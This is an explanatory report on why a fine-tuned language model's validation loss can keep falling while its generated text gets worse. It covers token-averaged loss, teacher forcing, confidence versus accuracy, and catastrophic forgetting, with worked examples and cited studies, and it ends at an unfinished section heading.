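# Why fine-tuning a language model can lower its generation quality while validation loss keeps falling

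## What validation loss measures and what people report

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. A clinic, for example, might fine-tune a general model on patients' questions and doctors' answers. The most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability the model assigns to each token in the example texts. During training, engineers track the validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts text held out of training. A falling validation loss usually means that training is going well.

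Sometimes validation loss falls during fine-tuning while the text the model generates gets worse. The model may repeat itself, write lists that don't end, or continue every prompt like a research abstract when it could previously chat casually. The loss is still computed correctly in these cases, but it measures how well the model predicts text someone else wrote, while people are complaining about text the model wrote.

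### From tokens to a loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. rOpenSci's *Using a GPT2 transformer model to get word predictability* uses the example "The apple doesn't fall far from the". The smallest GPT-2 gives "tree" a probability of about 0.76, "trees" 0.03 and "apple" 0.01, and spreads the rest over the other fifty thousand or so tokens.

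The usual score for such a prediction is the cross-entropy, −Σ y[w] log ŷ[w], a sum over every token w in the vocabulary, where ŷ is the model's distribution and y the correct one. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) explain why the formula is simpler than it looks: y is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all others, so a single term survives, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred costs 4.6. The loss on a text of N scored tokens is the average cost:

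loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

For the whole proverb, "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree.", the rOpenSci example lists these log-probabilities, here with the sign turned round and the probabilities worked out:

| Token | Probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.00002 | 10.9 |
| doesn | 0.004 | 5.50 |
| 't | 0.999 | 0.0008 |
| fall | 0.027 | 3.60 |
| far | 0.054 | 2.91 |
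| from | 0.47 | 0.745 |
| the | 0.81 | 0.207 |
| tree | 0.76 | 0.281 |
| . | 0.27 | 1.30 |

The opening "The" has no score because nothing precedes it. The nine losses add up to 25.4 nats, an average of 2.83. Guessing blindly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, a baseline that the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka recommends as a check on any new training run. GPT-2 does slightly worse than blind guessing on "apple", but once the proverb is recognisable, its loss is below one nat on each of the next few words.

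Perplexity is the exponential of this average, here about 17, which is equivalent to choosing among 17 equally likely tokens at each step. It depends on how the text is divided into tokens and how much context each prediction gets. In a demonstration in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the large GPT-2 scores 19.44 on a standard test text cut into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 on the same text when the blocks overlap by half. Perplexities from different set-ups are therefore not comparable. Within one training run the set-up stays fixed, so perplexity and loss rank the checkpoints (saved copies of the model at successive points in training) in exactly the same order, as Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) note in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

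Validation loss is computed on a held-out set, or validation set. This is usually part of the fine-tuning data, often about a tenth, which the engineers set aside before training. The loss therefore measures prediction only in the fine-tuning domain. In supervised fine-tuning, the average commonly covers only the answer tokens.

The choice of validation text matters a good deal, even in pretraining, the first and much larger round of training on general text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares a ranking of models by validation loss with a ranking by benchmark scores. The two rankings agreed only 42% when the loss was measured on held-out training documents. Agreement rose to 87% with selected web pages, 93% with benchmark text and 94% with code, but the code was chosen for its agreement with programming benchmarks, which inflates the last figure.

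### True text and the model's own text

When GPT-2 scored the proverb, it gave "apple" almost no chance, but it still made its next prediction from "The apple". At every position, the calculation gives the model the true preceding text, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing. Training uses it too, partly because it lets a computer process all positions of a text at once.

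In free-running generation, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and a program picks one, either by sampling or by always taking the most probable (greedy decoding). That token then joins the context for the next prediction. Validation loss is instead computed by predicting each token from the true text before it, so it includes no tokens the model generated. *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (2022) describes the mismatch between these two modes as a source of errors that can accumulate. How far they accumulate in fine-tuned models is a separate question.

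### What "generation quality" covers

Validation loss is measured in nats, but generation quality has no standard unit. Quality covers fluency, freedom from repetition, coherence between sentences, instruction following and factual accuracy. A model can get worse at one of these without getting worse at the others, so "the output got worse" means little without a specific measure.

Asking people to read two outputs and say which they prefer comes closest to measuring what users care about, but *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) objects that human evaluation is expensive, slow and not objectively reproducible. The cheaper substitute is a model judge, a second language model that grades outputs against written criteria, though the same paper warns that the judge's biases and limits affect the score. The criteria can also be very narrow.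 *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) prints a prompt that instructs the judge to flag sustained mechanical repetition, garbled text and empty output but to ignore correctness and usefulness, so an answer full of invented facts would pass.

One measure of repetition is the number of different words in the output divided by the total number of words. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used it on dialogue models, which tended to reply "I don't know" to almost anything. Nakamura, Sudoh and colleagues (2018), in *Another Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Dialogue Generation*, call it DIST-1 and report a score of 7.56, a record at the time, which is fewer than eight different words per hundred. Scores are this low because the count pools many replies and common words recur across them. A high score alone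 is weak evidence of good writing, since random words would also score high.

Zhou and colleagues addressed the measurement problem with IFEval, a set of around 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check. Typical instructions require a response to have at least 400 words or to use a given keyword at least three times. Because IFEval is reproducible, it is commonly used to gauge whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's general usefulness, though the program does not check whether the response makes sense. IFBench, a harder successor, has 58 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

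Factual accuracy is easiest to measure when questions have short reference answers. For instance, Chang and colleagues generate an answer to each mathematics problem by greedy decoding and check whether it exactly matches the reference. Speech recognition uses word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred words of the correct transcript.

### Reports from practitioners

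In a Hugging Face forum thread, *When is a generative model said to overfit?*, one reply gives the standard advice: "As long as perplexity keeps improving, keep training." This is a reasonable default. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared 224 fine-tuning runs of two 8-billion-parameter models on four business tasks, each run lasting one epoch (a single pass over the training data). The researchers measured loss on held-out examples from the same tasks and had GPT-5.5 grade the generated answers. With model, dataset and training method fixed, lower loss went with better grades, at rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 (−1 would be perfect agreement). Some of this agreement is expected, because the researchers had refined the training examples until they passed the same evaluation. For pretraining, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal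 Pretraining* (2026) also finds that validation loss predicts scores on other tasks across different training settings.

The cases below are anecdotes. People post when something looks odd, so the posts say nothing about how often it happens.

In *GPT-2 fine-tuning*, a user describes training GPT-2 on the titles and abstracts of about 50,000 scientific documents. When asked to continue "the weather outside is very sunny and…", the model wrote scientific prose, as if it had forgotten everything else. The user doesn't give a validation loss, but loss on held-out abstracts would hardly have revealed this problem, because the abstracts contain no casual text like the prompt.

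The second case concerns Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which writes its transcripts token by token. In *Validation loss is decreasing but WER is increasing in Whisper model training?*, a user reports that the word error rate fell at first, then rose from 13 to 28 after step 80 while the validation loss kept falling. The user suspects that a very small test set is the cause. One commenter calls it classic overfitting but notes that the validation loss was still improving at the end, which is not typical of classic overfitting. The commenter also assumes that the word error rate was measured on audio from outside the training domain. If so, the model improved on its own domain and got worse elsewhere, but nothing in the thread confirms this.

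The most detailed account is a developer's blog post, *Fine-Tuning Llama 3.2 3B on Medical QA*. The developer combined conversational medical answers with encyclopedia-style entries, trained on 9,229 examples for two epochs and held out 1,026. Loss on the held-out examples fell from 2.474 at step 150 to 2.275 at step 1,050, and training loss stayed close to it. The developer then tested the model on five questions. The answer about diabetes began correctly but turned into "Eye yawning", "Eye yolks", "Eye yogurt". Elsewhere the model invented a drug named "artuzofloxacin".

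The developer blames the encyclopedia half of the data, which was full of lists, and a decoding setting that stopped the program from repeating any sequence of three tokens, so a list had to continue with something new, however absurd. The repair changed the data mix, the layers under training, the number of epochs and the decoding all at once, so the post doesn't show which change fixed the problem. The model was judged "worse" than the previous week's model, whose loss of 2.495 came from different data, and the developer tested no early checkpoint of the new run. The post therefore documents terrible text from a model with low loss, but not text getting worse as the loss fell.

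Shorter reports have the same weakness. In *TRL*, a user stopped training a small model when the evaluation loss stopped improving and found that almost 30% of its outputs were empty. In *Smaller test/val loss but lower evaluation accuracy*, another user tuned LLaMA-7B on school mathematics problems with several methods and found that one method had lower loss but also lower accuracy than another. This compares different methods and doesn't show how loss and accuracy changed during training.

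### Four patterns

Posts like these get the label "overfitting" almost by reflex. The label fits some of them. Loss and quality can combine in four ways that call for different responses:

| Pattern | Validation loss in the domain | Quality of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain overfitting | rises | falls |
| Out-of-domain decline | falls | falls on other tasks |
| In-domain decline | falls | falls on the trained task |
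| Overfitting in the loss only | rises | improves or holds |

In ordinary overfitting, validation loss rises while training loss keeps falling. In *MiniGPT* (2026), a small model trained on Shakespeare reached its lowest validation loss, 1.478, at step 1,750. By step 5,000, the training loss had fallen to 0.61 and the validation loss had risen to 1.706. The rise in validation loss is a useful warning here, and stopping training earlier avoids the problem.

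Out-of-domain and in-domain decline are the puzzling cases, because validation loss doesn't rise when they occur. There is good evidence of out-of-domain decline from work that measures both validation loss and generation quality. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model that initially scored 0.78 on IFEval. After two epochs, validation loss on the new task was at about its minimum, and the IFEval score had already fallen.

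In-domain decline is much harder to document. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes close, using models trained on a graph-reasoning puzzle. The models' KL divergence from the data fell throughout training, but their coverage could get worse. For fixed data, KL divergence differs from the expected loss only by a constant. Coverage measures whether good answers keep enough probability to turn up in repeated sampling. The medical model is only a possible example of in-domain decline.

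In overfitting in the loss only, validation loss rises but generation quality does not fall. This differs from the problem in this report, but it is also evidence that validation loss does not always track quality. O'Neill and colleagues saw validation loss rise after two epochs while the judge's grades held or rose, and a user in *Whisper Finetuning* describes rising loss with a falling word error rate. IFEval scores fell in many of the O'Neill runs that went past two epochs, so a single run can fit two patterns, depending on which quality is measured.

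### The causes in brief

Before looking for anything deep, it pays to rule out faults in the software. A wrong tokenizer, a missing chat template or poor decoding settings can produce nonsense from a sound model, as Raschka points out, and a bug that lets the model use future tokens can produce a low loss from a bad one. The remaining causes lie in the training and in the measure:

- The loss is an average over tokens, so small gains on many easy tokens can outweigh a few bad mistakes at the tokens that decide where an answer goes.
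- Fine-tuning can erode or suppress earlier abilities that a validation set from the new domain never tests.
- In free-running generation an early mistake becomes part of the context, and later predictions start from text unlike anything in the training data.
- If the training text has faults, such as wrong facts or endless lists, a model that learns them will also predict held-out text with the same faults better.
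- Training can pile probability onto a few kinds of answer, which leaves the output narrow and the model too sure of its errors.
- Repeated passes over a small dataset can make the model memorise its examples, and a validation set of near-copies will reward that.

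## How an average over tokens can hide worse text

Validation loss is an average over tokens, so it can fall even if the model gets worse at predicting some of them, as long as it improves enough on the rest. The tokens that get worse may be the few words readers care about most, such as the name of a drug or the sign in an equation.

### Template and content

Suppose the clinic's example answers all follow one layout. Each has 200 tokens, of which 150 belong to the template (the greeting, the headings and the closing advice to see a doctor) and 50 carry the medical content. The losses below are invented.

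| | Tokens | Loss per token before | Loss per token after | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 150 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −67.5 nats |
| Content | 50 | 2.00 | 2.30 | +15.0 nats |
| Whole answer | 200 | 0.875 | 0.613 | −52.5 nats |

The average loss drops by 30%, which would look like an excellent run on a training chart. But the typical probability of the correct content token (its geometric mean) has fallen from 13.5% to 10%. Over 50 such tokens, this drop compounds to make the model about 3 million times less likely to write exactly the reference content. That figure overstates the harm, because other wordings may be just as good.

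With three template tokens for every content token, the average rises only if content loss rises by more than three times the drop in template loss. Here, content loss could have reached 3.35 before the average rose. Once the model knows the template, template loss can fall by only another 0.05 nats per token before it reaches zero, so further damage to the content soon raises the average. This masking should therefore be strongest early in fine-tuning, while the model is still learning the format.

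*What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives a crude demonstration with a real model. A short, sensible Chinese message had a perplexity of 17.21 (2.85 nats per token). When the researchers put a long string of nonsense words in front of it, the perplexity of the whole text fell to 5.85 (1.77 nats per token).

Loss also changes unevenly across tokens during real training. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. After every billion tokens, they recorded the loss on each token of a validation set of about 320,000. The overall loss fell smoothly, but loss dropped markedly on only 26% of the tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. The model still improved overall, with its average score on nine mathematics benchmarks rising from 13.4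 to 21.6, although its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 3.2 to 2.4.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in pretraining. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, they analysed more than a hundred runs in which validation loss followed a smooth curve. Loss on a single token typically stayed flat, dropped sharply over a short stretch of training, then levelled off. Loss rose on some tokens, and the curves they fitted had to allow for this.

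*Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest real counterpart to the template example. The researchers fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama models to use software tools, on examples full of stock phrases such as "Based on the user's request". To separate boilerplate from reasoning, they took 1% of the examples, shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the questions, and trained a copy of the model on these. Stock phrases remain predictable after shuffling, so the researchers classed a token as boilerplate if this training lowered its loss, and as reasoning otherwise.

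Ye and colleagues then looked at loss by token type on test questions that the ordinarily fine-tuned model got wrong, and concluded that the model had overfitted the boilerplate. When they gave more weight to whichever group had the higher loss, usually the reasoning tokens, the average score of Llama 3 8B on four tool-use benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 59.3. So equal weighting seems to give too little weight to the tokens that matter in data like this. The scores come from finished models, though, and don't show whether reasoning got worse during training while the overall validation loss fell.

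### Key tokens in long texts

Long documents are an extreme case, because a model can predict nearly every token from the few sentences before it. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity on short texts correlates strongly with performance on short tasks, but the correlation is much weaker for long ones.

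*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the averaging. In one test, LongEval, the model gets a long list of named lines, each with a number, and must give the number in one of them. The correct reply is a full sentence, but most of it repeats the question, and only the number requires finding the right line. In two models, as the prompts grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity on the number tracked accuracy closely, while perplexity on the rest of the sentence had almost no relation to it.

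Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed another way to find the key tokens. They compare the model's prediction of a token given everything before it with its prediction given only the last K tokens, where K is 4,096 in their main experiments:

LSD(xᵢ) = ln P(xᵢ | full context) − ln P(xᵢ | last K tokens)

A token is a key token if this long-short difference is above 2, meaning that the full context makes it more than 7.4 times as probable. The token must also have a probability of at least about 13.5% given the full context, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even then. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2. The resulting measure, LongPPL, is perplexity over the key tokens alone. A separate, capable model has to choose them, because the measure stopped distinguishing between models when each model chose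 its own key tokens.

Fang and colleagues computed both kinds of perplexity for nine models on the same reports and correlated them with scores on three long-text benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

Nine models is a small sample, but the gap is very large. However, the comparison is between different models, not checkpoints of one run.

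One of their fine-tuning runs comes closer to showing quality fall while validation loss improves. When they trained Mistral-7B on long scientific papers with the ordinary loss, its LongEval accuracy fell from 26% at step 50 to 12% at step 200, and its scores on the other two benchmarks slipped as well. With extra weight on tokens that benefit from the long context, LongEval accuracy was higher at every step but still fell, from 36% to 26%. They report benchmark scores but not validation loss for these runs, so it's unclear whether the loss was falling at the time.

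A measure limited to the obviously decisive tokens could miss a good part of what separates a correct sentence from an incorrect one. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared sentence pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", in which one word decides which sentence is correct. Across four open models, that word accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity on this task, and the rest came from other tokens.

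### A model that writes junk half the time

A model can also write whole texts of junk with almost no increase in loss. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, present this argument for images and credit it to van den Oord and Dambre. The same argument applies to text.

Imagine a program that flips a coin before writing. On heads a good model P writes the text, and on tails a bad model Q writes junk. The combined model M gives any text x the probability

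M(x) = ½ P(x) + ½ Q(x) ≥ ½ P(x)

and taking negative logarithms gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln 2.

On any held-out text, the combined model's total loss is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, higher than the good model's. For a 500-token text, that is 0.0014 nats per token. If the program writes junk 99% of the time, the bound rises to ln 100, or 4.6 nats per text, which is still only 0.0092 nats per token. The validation loss of the medical model described earlier fell by 0.2 nats per token during fine-tuning, more than 20 times that larger bound.

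The loss stays low because validation always supplies true text to continue. The combined model's prediction for the next token is a weighted average of P's and Q's predictions, and the weights depend on how well each has predicted the text so far. With 99% junk, the weight on the good model is

w = σ(ln P(prefix) − ln Q(prefix) − ln 99), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose Q picks tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, for a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and P predicts each true token with a loss of 2 nats. The weight on P, w, is 0.01 before the first token, 0.986 after one true token, and 0.999998 after two. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats of extra loss falls on the first token, and from then on the combined model predicts about as well as P. In free-running generation, there is no true text to shift the weight to P. If the first tokens are junk, Q gives them higher probability than P does,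 so the weight stays on Q and the model keeps generating junk.

A prompt is also true text, and it can sometimes solve the problem. Theis and colleagues point out that such a mixture could still do very well at filling in the missing part of an image. In supervised fine-tuning, however, P and Q could be two ways of answering the same prompt. The prompt then gives no evidence for either, and half the answers can be junk while raising the loss by at most 0.69 nats per answer. That increase is too small to notice when averaged over 500 tokens, but over a five-token answer it could reach a noticeable 0.14 nats per token.

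The argument proves that a model with a low loss can still generate bad text, but not that fine-tuning tends to produce such a model. Theis and colleagues also make the reverse argument. If the second model copies out memorised training examples 99% of the time, the samples look perfect and the loss again changes by at most 4.6 nats per text, so a few good outputs are also weak evidence of a good model.

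### Confidence in place of accuracy

Fang and colleagues considered whether perplexity misleads because the averaged tokens are unrepresentative or because log-probability is itself a flawed measure, and they favoured the first explanation. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) argue in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that both apply, because the loss mixes a model's accuracy with its confidence.

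Their simplest case is a model that chooses between two options and always has the same confidence, 1 − γ, in its choice. It is right on a share a of the questions. When it is right, the true answer had probability 1 − γ, and when it is wrong, the true answer had only γ. The average loss is therefore

loss = −a · ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) · ln γ.

Here are two models scored this way:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
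|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.592 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.562 |

Model B has the lower loss, although it makes 25% more mistakes. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token however narrow its margin, so model B's output is worse. Model A has the higher loss because it is underconfident. If its confidence matched its accuracy of 0.80, its loss would be 0.500, well below model B's.

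If model A's confidence rises to 0.75, its loss falls as long as its accuracy stays above 72.3%. Fine-tuning could lower the loss this way if the original model has low confidence in the new domain and training mostly raises that confidence.

Too much confidence distorts the comparison in the other direction. A model with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence has a loss of 0.929, far worse than model B's. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a similar effect in ordinary language models, whose benchmark scores kept improving during pretraining after validation loss had begun to rise. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option has the lowest loss, so it can improve while the loss on every option goes up.

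A real model's confidence varies from token to token, and Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single γ that fits a real set of results. The formula is more useful for showing the direction of the error than for estimating its size.

### Wrong copies with almost no loss

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a Transformer can make a definite mistake at almost no average cost. The task is to copy a string of 0s and 1s. Their theorem has four assumptions:

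- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the usual design for language models, with position encodings from a broad family that includes the common type called RoPE.
- It uses greedy decoding.
- Its log-probabilities have a finite lower limit, so no single error costs an infinite amount.
- There is an infinite string whose every opening segment the model copies correctly, with confidence of at least 1 − γ at each bit, where γ is below ½.

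Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large length N, the model copies some string of length N wrongly with an average loss below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model copies the original string with complete confidence, the average loss on these wrong copies approaches zero as N grows.

The proof relies on an earlier continuity result by Pasten and colleagues. When two long inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, such a Transformer gives almost the same predictions for both. If we flip one bit in a long string that the model copies correctly, the model still writes the original string, so its copy has one wrong bit. The loss on that bit may be large, but the average divides it by the string's length N. On a string of 1,000 bits, an error with a loss of 10 nats adds just 0.01 nats per bit.

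The researchers tried this with a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits and with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared strings of zeros with the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two kinds of string converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

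The theorem guarantees one such string at each large length but does not show how common such errors are in real text. The researchers also computed the loss along the model's own greedy output, so their measure differs slightly from validation loss under teacher forcing.

Veličković and colleagues used the parity task, in which a model must predict whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, to test how often selecting by loss would give the wrong checkpoint. They trained a Transformer for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On held-out strings of the same lengths, loss and accuracy (measured as F1 score) had a correlation of −0.94, so selecting by loss would have worked well.

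On strings of 128 bits, checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses and was also among the most confident, so its mistakes raised the loss by more than its better accuracy lowered it. Choosing by loss here would mean rejecting a good checkpoint, while the problem in fine-tuning is that it can mean accepting a bad one. Still, the experiment ties the failure to distribution shift, and fine-tuned models often receive prompts unlike anything in their validation set.

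### Why loss works better in pretraining

Loss is a good guide across large pretraining runs, although part of the evidence in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* compares one loss with another. Small models score near chance on benchmarks such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), so on these benchmarks the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead of having the models generate answers.

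*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) is a stricter test. The researchers chose their training recipes by validation loss alone and ran no benchmarks until near the end of the project. On those benchmarks, their best ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, beat their best model trained without extra regularisation by more than 9% on average.

Even in pretraining, some researchers now avoid relying on average token loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts benchmark scores from the losses on individual tokens. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, and reports better predictions than methods that first predict an intermediate measure, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

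The pretraining results don't carry over to small changes in fine-tuning, partly because the differences in loss are much smaller. A much larger model trained on more data gets better at both template and content, and the drop in its loss is much larger than the effects described above. Two neighbouring checkpoints of a fine-tuning run may differ by 0.02 nats per token, which formatting or confidence alone could explain. The model also has most of its abilities before fine-tuning begins, so much of the early drop in loss may come from learning the layout and style of the new examples.

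The other reason is the change of training data. In *SuperValid*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained three models with different designs and data mixtures and found that loss on held-out training data no longer consistently tracked the models' benchmark scores. Reweighting the tokens didn't fix this. When they switched the data partway through training, the curve relating loss to ability jumped, so the same loss now corresponded to a different level of ability. Loss on a separate validation set, which they wrote to cover the knowledge behind the benchmarks, kept a steady relationship with ability through the switch.

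Fine-tuning is a switch of this kind, usually from broad text to much narrower text, and the validation set normally changes along with the training data. O'Neill and colleagues' finding that loss agreed with grades doesn't contradict this, because it held within one fixed set-up and on the trained tasks.

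## Forgetting what the validation set does not test

The clinic's validation set contains only medical answers. A fine-tuned model could lose the ability to write code, or to keep an answer to three sentences when asked, without changing the validation loss. The training loss also averages only over the clinic's tokens, so it does not penalize the model for getting worse at other tasks. The model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that improves medical answers can make its code or casual conversation worse.

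Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is the usual explanation for out-of-domain decline. It can also make in-domain text worse, because a good medical answer depends on general abilities such as following the patient's instructions.

### Two tasks and one weight

A toy model has a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on an old task and (w − 3)² on a new one. Earlier training set w to 1, the best value for the old task, and fine-tuning now minimises only the new loss.

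| w | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |

Moving w from 1 to 2 lowers the new loss from 4 to 1 and raises the old loss from 0 to 1. An engineer who tracks only the new task sees just the middle column, where the loss falls until the end of training. Most of the harm comes late in training. Moving w from 1 to 1.5 lowers the new loss by 1.75 and raises the old loss by 0.25, while moving it from 2.5 to 3 lowers the new loss by only 0.25 and raises the old loss by 1.75.

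A model with billions of weights could in principle learn the new task without getting worse at the old one. Suppose the model has a second weight v that affects only the new task, whose loss becomes (w + v − 3)². Keeping w at 1 and raising v to 2 would bring both losses to 0. Gradient descent doesn't find this solution because nothing in the new loss favours keeping w at 1. From w = 1 and v = 0, raising either weight lowers the new loss equally fast, so both weights rise by the same amount and training stops at w = 2 and v = 1, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 1.

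Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They trained a small neural network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on problems involving two. After a single round on the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. Even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first. Changing the size of the network or the learning rate (the size of each update) didn't prevent the forgetting, which happened only when the network learned the two sets one after the other.

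Small language models still behave this way. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a 2-million-parameter model learned addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and a second kind of addition, one after another. Its accuracy on each task collapsed as it learned the next. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks and mixed them into the training data. So, like the model with two weights, it had enough capacity for all its tasks.

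### Validation loss falls while other losses rise

Marek and colleagues also ran two experiments in which they tracked validation loss. In the first, they pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. They stopped each run when the validation loss on mathematics began to rise, so that loss fell for essentially the whole run. Meanwhile, the model's loss on general web text rose.

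The second experiment used the same stopping rule with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The model got better at predicting held-out Verilog, but its average score on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge fell.

Neither experiment graded free-running text, but O'Neill and colleagues used generated answers to measure the drop in IFEval scores they found near the lowest validation loss. Together, these results make out-of-domain forgetting the best-documented way for quality to fall while validation loss improves.

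*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) also measured both fine-tuning validation loss and forgetting. It fits a separate formula to each, with average errors of 0.89% and 0.49% respectively. Forgetting is therefore quite predictable, but it follows a different curve from the validation loss. Fine-tuning on domains far from the pretraining data, such as a set of mathematics problems, caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

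### When capacity does run out

Some models lack the capacity to learn new material without forgetting old material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. They trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. The model could not reach a low loss on English and Spanish at once, so improving in one language made it worse at the other, even with a penalty for changing its English predictions. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish under the same kind of penalty without getting worse at English.

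This matters because developers often train small models on far more data than they need to, so that the finished model is cheap to run. Some are now trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a related problem in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. After instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on standard benchmarks than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

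Using a larger model doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, but apart from the Verilog test, nearly all their models had 46 million parameters or fewer. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned chat models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The larger models started out more capable, but at every size, reaching high accuracy on the new questions came with a substantial drop in performance on other tasks.

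### Training a chat model on company documents

The AI company Thinking Machines gives a detailed example in *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025). It wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and could still hold a useful conversation. It started from Qwen3-8B, an open chat model from Alibaba, and measured the model's accuracy on questions about the documents and its score on IFEval.

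To protect the model's chat abilities, the researchers mixed the documents with general chat data. They took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection, and had Qwen3-8B answer them, so that this part of the training would reinforce the model's existing behavior.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
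| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after a recovery stage | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone raised the knowledge score by 25 points and lowered the instruction-following score by 40. Making chat data 30% of the mix prevented most of that drop but reduced the knowledge gain, and no mix kept the original IFEval score.

IFEval scores fell during training in every mix. When the learning rate declined steadily towards zero, the scores levelled off and then partly recovered. With LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the originals fixed, the model learned less about the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

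Training on raw documents changed how the model answered questions, although the documents weren't in question-and-answer form. Thinking Machines had thought that such a large model might change its behaviour only on text like the training documents.

The recovery stage used on-policy distillation, in which the fine-tuned model replied to the Tulu 3 prompts and the original Qwen3-8B scored its replies. This raised IFEval from 79% to 83%, which suggests that the model had not completely lost its ability to follow instructions. Accuracy on the document questions also rose, from 36% to 41%, even though the stage used no company documents. The model evidently had some of that knowledge already but had become worse at using it in its answers.

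Thinking Machines doesn't report validation loss for any of these runs. Loss on held-out company documents probably fell, since the model could answer more questions about them. The published results show that the model gained knowledge of its new domain while its general behaviour got worse.

### Even a model's own text can do harm

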